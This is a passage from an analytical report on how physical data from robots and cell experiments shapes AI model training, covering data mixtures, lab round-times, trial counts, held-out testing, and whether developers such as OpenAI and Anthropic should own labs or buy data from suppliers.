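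*HumanScale* treats preparing human video as work that software can do for a one-time computing cost. This may be true for finding duplicates or estimating the position of a visible hand. But Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao that human review is still essential when hands move subtly, objects are partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins. Those moments often involve contact, so they may be the ones a robot most needs to learn from.

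In the teleoperation example, a usable hour would cost about 250 yuan instead of 380 if the robot were free. Doubling the share of hours that are usable would cut the cost to about 190 yuan. Companies that want cheaper data may therefore gain more from better training and earlier checks than from cheaper robots.

Experiments on cells also have a minimum duration, because cells need about a week to respond to a perturbation, whether the dish contains a thousand or a million.

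## How physical data change the training of a model

Once a developer has collected the text for a text-only model, every later stage of training runs on computers, so faster chips shorten the whole process. A model of robots or cells often begins with the same web data, but its later stages also depend on equipment whose speed is limited by how fast robot arms move and cells grow.

### From web data to the target robot

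Developers usually train on the broadest and cheapest data first and the most expensive last. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, describes a typical example. The company started with a public model already trained on web text and images, and trained it further on questions about space and planning. It then added recordings from many kinds of robot, followed by recordings from its own two-armed robot, and finished with reinforcement learning. CellGemma's developers used a similar order in biology.

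According to *HumanScale*, the reason for this order is that pretraining benefits most from scale and variety, which human video supplies cheaply, and post-training on the target robot can then close the embodiment gap. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, tested this by training a model on 50,000 hours of human video and then on 50 robot demonstrations per task. When they changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts across four tasks, while a version trained without the human video succeeded once.

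A late stage can also undo some of the benefits of an earlier one. Most human video comes from a single head camera, but many robots also have cameras on their wrists. When Ma and colleagues introduced the wrist cameras in the last stage, one version of their model fell from a 46% success rate to about 34% on simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, although it did almost as well in familiar scenes. A different design lost only 2.5 percentage points, and the team recovered most of that by first training on about 1,000 hours of human video that included wrist cameras.

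### How developers choose the shares

*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026), from the Russian company Sber, describes a training method in unusual detail. The team started with Cosmos 3 Edge, an Nvidia model that predicts how a scene will change. They trained it on 1,675 hours of recordings, about three-quarters real and the rest simulated, from 20 families of two-armed robots. They then adapted it to Sber's own humanoid, Green.

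Sidorov and colleagues gave fixed shares of the training data to Green and to a family of robots whose arms match those in a common simulated benchmark. They weighted each of the other groups by the square root of its number of clips, where a clip shows one complete subtask. Sampling recordings in proportion to their number could have let the largest datasets dominate training. For the Nvidia model, one dataset supplied 81% of the robot hours.

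Suppose one robot has 90,000 clips and another has 10,000:

| Weighting rule | Robot with 90,000 clips | Robot with 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 90% | 10% |
| Square root of the number | 75% | 25% |
| Number to the power 0.43, as in π0 | 72% | 28% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |

With the square-root rule, the model trains on each clip from the smaller dataset three times as often as on each clip from the larger one. This preserves variety, but if the smaller dataset is very small, the model may memorise its clips.

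The team uses three-quarters of the training examples to teach the model to predict video, and only 15% to teach it to choose movements from an instruction and a starting image. Failed attempts are useful for predicting video, because a dropped cup still shows how cups fall, but the team leaves them out of the examples that teach the robot what to do. In simulation, policies that started from GreenWAM succeeded 5.4% more often than policies that started directly from the Nvidia model.

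Other developers use very different mixtures. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes more than 53,000 hours of human video, 11,000 of simulation and 8,000 from real robots. *PRIME W0* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on teleoperation, with some recordings from handheld grippers. *OpenWAM* (2026) sets the shares in its mixture by counting video frames, because recordings with more frames per second would otherwise get more weight.

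| Model | Human video | Handheld grippers | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-RA 0.5 (hours) | 74% | 0% | 15% | 11% |
| OpenWAM (frames) | 30% | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| PRIME W0 (hours) | 0% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

These differences partly reflect what data each team could get. Developers also set most data sources' shares by rule of thumb, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). The few controlled tests suggest that each source teaches a model something different. In tests of π0.5, recordings from other robots and places mattered most in unfamiliar homes, while web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects.

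Adding human video to a fixed amount of robot data can help. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, and the success rate on 20 real tasks rose from 20% to 30.5% without any demonstrations of those tasks. But *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites another group's finding that a policy gets worse when the ratio of human to robot data is too high.

Finding a good mixture of training data is easier for models that work only with text and images. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best ratios for small trial models also worked for larger ones. *ProMix* (2026) automates the search for a good mixture of robot data, but a developer still has to run a robot to test whether the chosen mixture works in the real world.

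### Practice in real time

Reinforcement learning suits software because a computer can create the whole environment. When a language model is trained to program, each attempt is a file that a computer can test in seconds. Developers can run thousands of copies at once and restore the original file after a failure. Faster computers speed up both the model and its environment.

A robot pouring a cup of tea has to wait for the tea to flow, and would spill it if the arm moved ten times faster. Suppose a policy needs 10,000 attempts, each taking two minutes plus another minute to reset the scene. One robot would need 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. A hundred robots could finish in five hours, but somebody would have to buy them and reset a hundred scenes after each round of attempts.

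Biologists have no reset at all, and must grow and perturb new cells for each attempt.

This makes each attempt valuable, so Physical Intelligence uses failures and human corrections for training, as well as successes. Most developers still do much less in post-training. Only seven of the 22 main robot models that Kadam and Parsa compare were post-trained in a distinctive way, and the default is to imitate demonstrations from the target robot.

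### Waiting for the laboratory

Suppose a team trains a model for two days and then spends 19 days testing its predictions on cells: seven to grow the cells, seven for the perturbation to take effect, and five for sequencing and checks. The next round of training depends on the results, so each round takes 21 days.

| Change | Days per round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 |
| Computing ten times faster | 19.2 | 19 |
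| Sequencing and checks five times faster | 17 | 21 |
| Both | 15.2 | 24 |

Making the computing ten times faster would shorten the round by less than 9%, and even instant computing would leave 19 days of laboratory work. Automation can shorten the last five of those days but not the other fourteen.

Running more experiments in parallel can reduce the number of rounds. In the earlier search through 1,024 doses, one well per round halves the range and three divide it into four parts, so three wells need half as many rounds. If each round takes 21 days, the choices include:

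| Wells per round | Rounds | Total wells | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 210 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 105 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 42 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 21 |

Using three wells per round instead of one halves the time to 42 days, but halving it again to 21 days takes 33 times as many wells per round.

Parallel experiments work well here because the team can list every possible dose in advance. They help less when a result leads to an experiment that nobody had considered. For example, if a drug turns out to act through an unexpected gene, the team will need another round to perturb that gene, unless the first round happened to include it. Using more animals also can't shorten a year-long study of ageing.

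A team can keep its laboratory busy by starting a new group of experiments every week. It would then get results every week, but each group would still take 21 days, so the team would have to choose the next two groups before seeing the first group's results.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Developers also have to test whether a new model is better than the old one, and small improvements take a surprising number of trials to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent trials per model is

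n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For success rates of 40% and 45%, n = 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530.

XDOF's six Ember-0 stations can run 480 trials a day, as 凤凰网 reports. At that rate, testing two models would take:

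| Success rates | Trials per model | Days for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | about 20 | less than 0.1 |
| 40% and 60% | about 95 | 0.4 |
| 40% and 50% | about 385 | 1.6 |
| 40% and 45% | about 1,530 | 6.4 |
| 40% and 42% | about 9,500 | 40 |

Large improvements are easy to confirm, so 40 attempts were plenty for the test with the changed tablecloth and lighting. But training often advances through many small improvements. Comparing ten data mixtures to detect a five-point gap between any two would take about a month on the six stations, and somewhat longer after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive across so many comparisons.

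The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If a badly mounted camera causes one failure, it will probably cause more. Similarly, 30 attempts with the same pair of tongs are weaker evidence of a robot's general ability than attempts at 30 different tasks. Robots also wear out, so testing one model in the morning and the other in the afternoon could favour the first.

Simulation allows many more tests than real robots do. Ma and colleagues run each version of their model 7,500 times in simulation, which would take more than two weeks on XDOF's stations, so they could not have made as many comparisons on real robots. However, they report the best version separately for each type of test, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

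A simulated test may measure the wrong thing. LIBERO, the most widely reported simulated benchmark for these policies, has become so easy that models with no robot pretraining score around 97% or more. Kadam and Parsa also describe a version in which the objects start in slightly different places. Two well-known policies that had scored above 90% failed every time on this version.

Better organisation can make tests on real robots cheaper. AutoEval, one of the systems in the survey, resets scenes and detects success automatically, so it can run all night, and its scores closely match those from tests run by people. Another, RoboArena, spreads the work across seven institutions that use the same type of robot. Evaluators compare two policies without knowing which is which, and more than 600 of these comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than testing in one place.

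### Holding out cell types and laboratories

A virtual cell model can score well by learning the systematic errors in a laboratory's measurements. Suppose one laboratory's reagents make a gene look 20% more active than it is. That laboratory measured nearly all the cells treated with a certain drug, while other laboratories measured the untreated cells. A model trained on these data may learn that the drug makes the gene more active, even if the drug has no effect on it.

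If researchers hold out a random tenth of the cells for testing, those cells will have the same batch effect as the training cells, so the wrong prediction will seem accurate when tested. Holding out all the cells from another laboratory that tested the drug would reveal the error.

To test whether a model works on a new cell type, researchers have to hold out whole cell types, as the Arc Institute did with the perturbation responses in its 2026 contest. Several laboratories need to measure the same cell types, because if only one measured the held-out type, a poor score could come from either the cells or the laboratory. Developers also have to check that the held-out data were not in a public collection used to pretrain the model.

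A large number of cells can make such a test look more convincing than it is. A million cells from one held-out type show only whether the model works on that type. Suppose a model and a simple baseline each have an even chance of doing better on any cell type. The model would beat the baseline on both of two held-out types 25% of the time, and on all of five types 3% of the time. Researchers therefore need several held-out types, each of which takes weeks to measure. Once developers have trained a model on those types or repeatedly adjusted it to do well on them, they need new types to test it.

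### How much intelligence can replace experiments

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that making AI more intelligent brings less benefit when something else is scarce. Particle physicists, for example, are very clever and have plenty of theories, but they lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Cells and animals also develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

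Amodei thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he doubts it could fit 100 years into one.

The main reply is that better models need fewer experiments. If a project takes R rounds, its total length is

R × (computing time + laboratory time)

A project with 20 rounds of 21 days takes 420 days. Making the computing ten times faster cuts this to 384 days. A model that chose experiments well enough to finish in five rounds would cut it to 105 days, with the cells growing at the same rate.

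Amodei accepts much of this. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He thinks more ability could have led to discoveries like this sooner. He also expects AI to invent methods that shorten laboratory time, such as experiments in a dish that replace ones on live animals. The disagreement is about how few rounds of experiments would be enough. Amodei thinks some will always be necessary, because experiments can reveal things that nobody could have worked out by reasoning.

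Some evidence supports the reply. Claude's protein designs succeeded more often than usual, so each working binder took fewer tests. In robotics, Ma and colleagues compared a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video with one pretrained on 500 hours. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, the 5,000-hour model succeeded 42% of the time with 25 robot demonstrations per task, while the 500-hour model succeeded 38% of the time with 50. The better model needed half as many demonstrations, but it had used ten times as much human video. This is good evidence that cheap physical data can replace expensive physical data, but it doesn't show that intelligence can replace both.

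Researchers could test this directly by giving several generations of general-purpose models the same unsolved laboratory problem, with the same starting data and number of wells per round. The problem must be unpublished so that no model can remember the answer. Researchers would count the rounds each model needed to reach a target, and compare these counts with the number needed by a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. If successive generations needed 20, 10 and 5 rounds, the reply to Amodei would look strong. If they all needed about 12 despite large improvements in other abilities, the limit would probably lie in the experiments.

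The researchers could then give an older model twice as much starting data. If it caught up with the newest model, the extra data would have been as useful as the newest model's extra intelligence. They would need to repeat the test on many problems, since a model could solve any one of them early with a lucky guess. A single 20-round project with human cells would take 14 months, and the models might be out of date before it finished, so it would be better to start with bacteria that grow overnight.

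## The case for AI developers owning the equipment

A developer with its own robots and laboratory can decide each day what to measure next. This is a major reason to expect AI developers to collect physical data themselves instead of buying it. OpenAI has built a robot-data laboratory in San Francisco and is designing a humanoid, and Anthropic runs a wet lab in the Bay Area.

### Speed, quality and secrecy

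The earlier example of a 21-day round of cell experiments assumed the laboratory was free whenever the team needed it. Suppose a contract lab, a firm that runs experiments for paying customers, adds ten days for agreeing the method, shipping samples and waiting for a machine. Each round then takes 31 days, and the team completes about 12 rounds a year instead of 17. The delay can matter more with robots because recording is so quick. If a policy keeps knocking over cups when it reaches from the left, a developer with its own operators can record fifty such reaches in an afternoon, while an outside supplier would need a new order first.

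Quality is also easier to control when the people who train the model can watch the people who record the data. In XDOF's experiment, T-shirt demonstrations that had all passed inspection made the robot worse, because it copied the operators' hesitations. A buyer who received only the finished files might have taken weeks to find the cause. XDOF is itself a supplier to other companies, however, and it found the problem by training a robot on its own recordings. This supports keeping collection and training in the same company, which is usually but not always the AI developer.

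Orders for data can also reveal a developer's plans. A company that asks for 10,000 recordings of cable insertion has told its supplier what its robot can't do, and that supplier may also sell to the company's rivals. Contracts can forbid a supplier to disclose the order or resell the recordings, but some Chinese collectors already secretly copy the footage they sell.

### Designing the body with the model

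A robot's body limits the data it can produce. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's job advertisements, argues that a team that can't change the hardware has to train its model to tolerate the hardware's errors. A team that controls both the hardware and the model can change the robot to make the next model's task easier.

Gears are a good example. Suppose the gears in a robot's shoulder have 0.2° of slack, and the gripper is 60 cm away. The gripper can then drift by

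600 mm × 0.0035 = 2.1 mm

without the motor turning at all (0.2° is about 0.0035 radians). In the simulated peg task described earlier, the number of demonstrations needed rose steeply as the clearance approached 2.35 mm. The simulated arm and this one are different systems, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Still, tighter gears might save a company from recording tens of thousands of demonstrations.

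*OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks a humanoid's "brain" is harder to create than its body. If so, a developer might do better to buy a good body and spend its effort on the model. Physical Intelligence already trains on many different robots.

### OpenAI's first robotics team

OpenAI was interested in robots before chatbots. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, traces this interest to a 2016 research plan that included a robot for basic housework. OpenAI's robotics team tried to avoid collecting much physical data by training in simulation. Its robot hand, Dactyl, learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019.

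The simulator kept varying the friction, the weight of the object and the way the hand moved, to prepare the policy for a real hand. The real hand made mistakes but kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later blamed the shortage of robot data and said that other methods offered a more efficient path to human-like AI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Fortune). The company focused on language models, whose training data was already on the web, and released ChatGPT in 2022.

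OpenAI next tried working through other companies. Its startup fund led a $23.5 million investment in the humanoid maker 1X in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI invested in another humanoid company, Figure, and agreed to develop AI models for Figure's robots. It also rebuilt its own robotics team that year.

Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company can't outsource its robots' AI, because the AI has to fit the particular hardware. Figure then released its own model, Helix. Figure left its AI supplier for the reasons that supporters of ownership give, although Adcock was also promoting a competing product.

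### The laboratory and the hiring

OpenAI began building its data laboratory in the same month. 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) relays a Business Insider investigation from January 2026, which found about 100 data collectors working there in three shifts. They steered Franka robot arms with 3D-printed controllers. Early tasks included putting a rubber duck in a cup, and later ones included folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. The laboratory had more than quadrupled in size, and OpenAI was planning a second one in Richmond, California.

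A hundred people can't record much data. If each worked 300 shifts a year and produced 2.5 usable hours per shift, roughly the rate at the Chinese stations described earlier, they would record 75,000 usable hours a year. Generalist already has half a million hours of human recordings. A laboratory of this size makes more sense for learning which data help, or for recording the last, most valuable share, than for supplying all the data a robot needs.

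OpenAI's job advertisements suggested that it had bigger plans. On 19 September 2026, 虎嗅 found 27 robotics openings on OpenAI's website, up from 11 in May. The company wanted engineers to design actuators, the motors and gears that move a robot's joints, and to build rigs that measure the actuators' torque, heat and wear. Data collection managers would track downtime, output per operator and data quality. Field engineers would keep the recording stations running with almost no interruptions.

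OpenAI was preparing to manufacture robots as well as study them. In an advertisement for a supply-chain manager, it called itself "a growing hardware company" and described moving from prototypes to mass production. In January it had also invited American manufacturers to submit proposals to supply motors, gearboxes and power electronics, and was due to choose among them in 2027. Altman wants to demonstrate a humanoid in public that year.

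虎嗅 suggests that the robots could first work in OpenAI's own data centres. OpenAI would then own the robots, choose their tasks and keep every recording of their failures, without negotiating with a customer.

### What the November reorganisation settles

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its separate robotics team. The researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the larger Applied organisation under Greg Brockman. OpenAI still had a booth reserved at that week's robotics conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty. The team had existed since 2024, though 宋 gives its age as 166 days, counting from Altman's public launch of "OpenAI Robotics" around the start of June.

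Sceptics of ownership can point to OpenAI's explanation. At the start of the year, its researchers expected progress in robotics to come from video generators such as Sora. Astra then controlled robots directly, and OpenAI decided its robotics researchers should work on its general models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". A company that believes this has less reason to run its own large data operation.

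Supporters of ownership can point out that OpenAI still employs hardware staff and still plans the humanoid. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineer David Schnurr said the company had 15 related jobs open, out of more than 800 openings. That is fewer than the 27 found in September, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of job. Moving robotics researchers closer to the main model could also make it easier to train that model on OpenAI's own robot recordings. This would fit Playground's suspicion that developers have begun to train general-purpose models for robot use.

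The reorganisation strongly suggests that OpenAI no longer thinks robots need a separate kind of model. But it offers little evidence about who will collect the data, because OpenAI has not announced any change to the data laboratory or said how it will divide staff, money and computing power. Opening the Richmond laboratory would suggest that the company still wants to record data at scale. Choosing suppliers in 2027 would show that it is serious about hardware, but a company can build robots and still buy most of its training data.

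### Anthropic's wet lab

Anthropic moved into biology in 2026 by buying Coefficient Bio, a startup whose founders had worked at the drug company Genentech, for a reported $400 million in stock. Anthropic confirmed the purchase but not the price. According to R&D World, the startup had built software that helped AI plan drug research, manage dealings with regulators and find drug candidates. The deal brought in people and software, so it gives little evidence of whether Anthropic wanted to own laboratory equipment.

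Anthropic's laboratory is better evidence. The company formed a molecular biology research group in spring 2026 and confirmed in September that it had a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants AI agents and people to work together at every step of an experiment. The company concluded that this required its own laboratory and a single team to both train Claude in biology and run the experiments.

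Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, gave Reuters the more practical reason that some things are "much faster in our own hands". The Reuters story, which Ya Libnan published as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), also mentions the value of firsthand experience. Someone who has watched cells die because a reagent was too old may ask a model better questions about a failed experiment.

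Even so, Anthropic doesn't try to do everything itself. Kauderer-Abrams compares its mix of in-house and outside work to that of a typical biotechnology company. Adaptyv and Twist made and tested the proteins in Claude's binder study, and the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are research partners. A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery.

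Anthropic has disclosed that its laboratory works only at the lowest two of the four biosafety levels. Level 2 permits work with many microbes that cause human disease, but Anthropic says the laboratory handles no pathogens that can infect people. Human scientists do all the work there, and Amodei said of Claude running the equipment itself, "we aren't doing that today". However, Reuters' sources say the company wants Claude to direct laboratory robots, and Anthropic has released the Model Hardware Standard to help AI operate equipment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the company's announcement mentions no outside audit or biosafety committee.

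### An enzyme and a dispute over credit

The laboratory's first announced finding came mostly from existing data. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. This took 21 hours and about 950 agent sessions. In bacteria-infecting viruses with unusually large genomes, Claude noticed a family of these enzymes beside a series of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic calls the system ART. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as a strange pattern of repeated DNA.

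Nobody yet knows what ART does, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active. Answering those questions requires experiments, so the finding supports having a laboratory close to the model. It doesn't show that a developer needs to produce its own training data, because the search used existing sequence databases.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years but had not published the work. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

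Both accounts could be true. Several groups can notice the same pattern in the same databases, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Nobody has published evidence that Claude learned about ART from Mestre's team.

Anthropic has since announced a second finding, the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes, the group of simple cells that includes bacteria. This is closer to producing physical data, because solving such a structure normally takes the kind of measurements that fill the Protein Data Bank. But a useful training set would need thousands of structures, and Anthropic has not announced anything like Illumina's atlas.

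### Google DeepMind and the robot makers

Google DeepMind relies more on partners for its robots. In November 2026 it reported a trial in which Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, sorted metal brackets at Mercedes factories in Germany and Hungary. One Gemini model followed the production order and judged progress, while another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网. The trial let Google DeepMind test its models on a real production line without owning the factory or making the robot. However, it covered only one task, and the companies have not published long-term failure rates.

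In science, Google DeepMind has moved towards owning more equipment. In December 2025 it announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain, where robots would make and test new materials.

Robot makers, which already build the equipment, are training their own models. Tesla hires its own data collectors for its humanoid. Unitree used about 2,500 hours of real robot data to train one of its models, and the Chinese robot maker AgiBot is still collecting data and training models. Figure has arranged to use up to 100,000 AI chips through the computing company Nscale, according to 宋.

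| Company | What it does itself | What it gets from others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Records robot data and designs a humanoid | Franka arms, and parts from suppliers it has yet to choose |
| Anthropic | Runs a wet lab | Production and testing of some proteins |
| Google DeepMind | Trains robot models and plans a materials laboratory | Apptronik's robots and Mercedes' factories |
| Figure | Builds humanoids and trains their models | Computing power from Nscale |
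| Unitree | Builds robots and trains some models | GPT-6 for some tasks |

Robot makers have data that AI developers can't easily buy. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, who points out that companies working on factory floors gather data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce. This argument favours whoever runs the robots, so it would favour OpenAI only if OpenAI had robots in use.

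The advantage is worth less if a model needs little data from the site where it will work. Nvidia's GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks that it had never trained on with the target robot. After five demonstrations per task, it succeeded 95% of the time. The demonstrations for each task took less than three minutes to record, so all 50 tasks needed less than two and a half hours. A factory could record that much data itself for whichever model it had bought.

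### Cost and distraction

Recording robots is a tiny part of OpenAI's spending, even though the company reportedly had operating losses of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is preparing for a possible stock-market listing. If 100 collectors each worked 2,400 hours a year at $48 an hour, the top rate Tesla once advertised, their annual wages would come to $11.5 million, about 0.1% of that quarter's loss. Even if robots, premises and engineers added several times that amount, the laboratory would be cheap by OpenAI's standards. Manufacturing humanoids would cost far more, so cost is a much stronger objection to building robots than to collecting data.

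Altman considered separating the robotics and consumer hardware businesses from OpenAI so that outside investors could fund them. OpenAI dropped the idea, partly because it might still have had to include the businesses' losses in its own accounts.

Distraction is a more serious problem than wages. Altman told OpenAI in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company has since shut down Sora to free computing power for other work. If OpenAI had spent the early 2020s recording robot arms, it might have reached ChatGPT later, and its robotics team would have had no general-purpose model as good as Astra to build on. This objection is weaker for Anthropic, because biology is already one of its largest areas by staff and resources, and it sells its models to drug companies.

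### Customers who may become rivals

Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk use Anthropic's tools, and two people familiar with Anthropic's biology work told Reuters that customers may worry about what Anthropic could learn from them. A drug company's questions to Claude might reveal which protein it is targeting years before it files a patent.

Anthropic says it is not competing with pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that it may license its discoveries to them instead of selling drugs itself. In June, however, Anthropic said it would start early-stage drug programmes for diseases that other companies find financially unattractive. Choosing those diseases limits the overlap with other companies' work, but a protein involved in a neglected disease can also matter in one that is profitable to treat.

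Mestre's complaint shows how hard this worry is to dispel. Anthropic may have kept his team's information separate from its own research, but Mestre can't inspect its training data. A drug company whose project resembled a later Anthropic discovery would be in the same position, with much more money at stake. Independent audits of who can read customers' data would help, as would contracts that ban training on that data. Without such protections, some customers may prefer a supplier that has no laboratory.

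## The case for outside suppliers and shared facilities

A firm that sells robot recordings or laboratory tests can work for several rival developers at once if it doesn't build AI models that compete with theirs. Google DeepMind is unlikely to order recordings from OpenAI's data laboratory, but both could buy from the same independent supplier. When one customer has nothing to record, the supplier can use its robots for another, and it can charge each customer less than a private site would cost.

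### Sharing the cost of a site

How much a developer saves depends on how much data it needs. Take an illustrative example with invented prices. A recording site costs $40 million a year in rent, robots and permanent staff, however much it produces, and each usable hour costs another $20. A supplier charges $60 an hour. A developer that needs h hours a year pays 40,000,000 + 20h to own a site and 60h to buy the data. The two costs are equal when

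h = 40,000,000 ÷ (60 − 20) = 1,000,000

| Usable hours a year | Cost of owning | Cost per hour of owning | Cost of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $45 million | $180 | $15 million |
| 500,000 | $50 million | $100 | $30 million |
| 1,000,000 | $60 million | $60 | $60 million |
| 2,000,000 | $80 million | $40 | $120 million |

Suppose four developers each need 500,000 hours of recordings. If each ran its own site, each would spend $50 million. One supplier with the same costs could record all 2 million hours for $80 million and sell them for $120 million, saving each customer $20 million. If three of the four customers left, the supplier would lose $20 million, because it would earn $30 million and spend $50 million.

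OpenAI's laboratory is small by this measure. At roughly 75,000 usable hours a year and the same saving of $40 an hour, owning it would pay only if its fixed costs were below $3 million a year. They are probably higher, so OpenAI presumably has reasons other than price for owning it.

Philipp Wu, the chief executive of the robot-data company XDOF, thinks AI labs will be glad to avoid collecting robot data themselves. A large operation needs "hundreds of thousands of square feet with hundreds of robots", he says in SiliconANGLE's *Robotic teleoperation data startup XDOF launches with $70M in funding* (2026), and somebody has to maintain and calibrate the robots and train the operators. A specialist can also use what it learns from one customer's mistakes when it collects data for the next. For example, XDOF found that hesitant T-shirt demonstrations ruin a policy, which is useful to know for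 anyone recording demonstrations of laundry tasks.

### Businesses that sell data and tests

Memories.ai is the best-documented seller of first-person video. It told Shao that its customers include three of the top five AI labs, but withheld their names because of non-disclosure agreements. Besides selling raw footage, it uses software to describe what happens at each moment, so a developer can search for people tightening lids without watching hours of cooking. It also trains Nvidia's Cosmos models on video chosen for a customer's task.

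The company wants to collect more than 10 million hours by March 2027 but has raised only $16 million. At the Chinese cost of about $15 per usable hour, 10 million usable hours would cost about $150 million. Its plan therefore depends on steady orders, much cheaper recording or a loose definition of an hour. If it fails, customers have plenty of alternatives. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that a surprising number of people at a robotics conference in San Francisco in August worked at data-collection startups.

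XDOF sells robot data and runs tests such as Ember-0. By June 2026 it had raised $70 million and had just over 60 employees and about 20 active customers, including some frontier AI labs. It offers three kinds of recording, from most specialised to broadest: teleoperation of the customer's own type of robot, teleoperation of more general rigs, and people doing everyday tasks. It also cleans and labels the recordings. To advertise its services, it gave away ABC-130K, a dataset of 130,000 demonstrations by two-armed robots.

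A firm that sells training data and also grades the resulting robots has a conflict of interest. Customers might do well on Ember-0 because they bought recordings of similar tasks from the company that designed it. Publishing which customers bought such recordings would make the scores easier to trust.

Contract labs do the equivalent work in biology. Adaptyv Bio lets a person or an AI agent submit a protein's amino acid sequence through a website or a programming interface. Its software converts the sequence into DNA code, and the lab assembles the DNA. Robots then mix it with protein-making machinery taken from cells, and an instrument measures how tightly the protein binds its target. For Anthropic's binder study, Adaptyv measured each protein at five concentrations of the target and did everything twice. It successfully made 95% of the designs.

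The American company Twist Bioscience spreads the cost of its DNA factory across many customers. In one quarter of 2026 it shipped about 369,000 genes and supplied roughly 2,650 customers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience*. Revenue was $118.4 million, or about $45,000 per customer, which is far too little for a customer to run its own factory. The number of genes rose 56% in a year while the number of customers rose only 7%, so existing customers are ordering much more. Twist Bioscience expects orders for AI-driven discovery to at least double in its 2026 financial year. Amazon has chosen it as a wet-lab partner for its drug discovery software.

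Instrument makers supply the machines that contract labs use. Adaptyv and Twist both measured Anthropic's designs on machines from Carterra, according to SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* (2026). Carterra says its machines can use as little as 1% of the sample that older ones need, because they test many proteins on one surface. It can sell them to both contract labs and AI developers, so it earns money whichever of them owns the equipment. An instrument maker can also produce data itself, as Illumina did with its cell atlas.

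### Partnerships and public facilities

Copying a dataset costs almost nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the measurements, unless it can keep the results to itself. Nonprofits and governments can pay for data that would otherwise not be collected.

The successor to Tahoe-100M is a compromise between open and private data. Arc Institute says it, Biohub and Tahoe Therapeutics chose the drugs and disease models together and are sharing the cost. Tahoe does the experiments with its own technology. The three partners get the results first and have promised to release them publicly later, though Arc's announcement doesn't include a date. The head start gives a company like Tahoe something in return for its work. Open release matters to everyone else. People have downloaded Tahoe-100M more than 250,000 times, and the runners-up in Arc's 2026 contest had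 no laboratory.

Public facilities can also provide equipment that no single user could afford. Many of the structures in the Protein Data Bank were determined using publicly funded particle accelerators. The US Department of Energy gives free time on its accelerators to researchers who will publish their results, and charges the full cost to companies that want to keep theirs secret. Diamond Light Source, near Oxford, has a similar policy.

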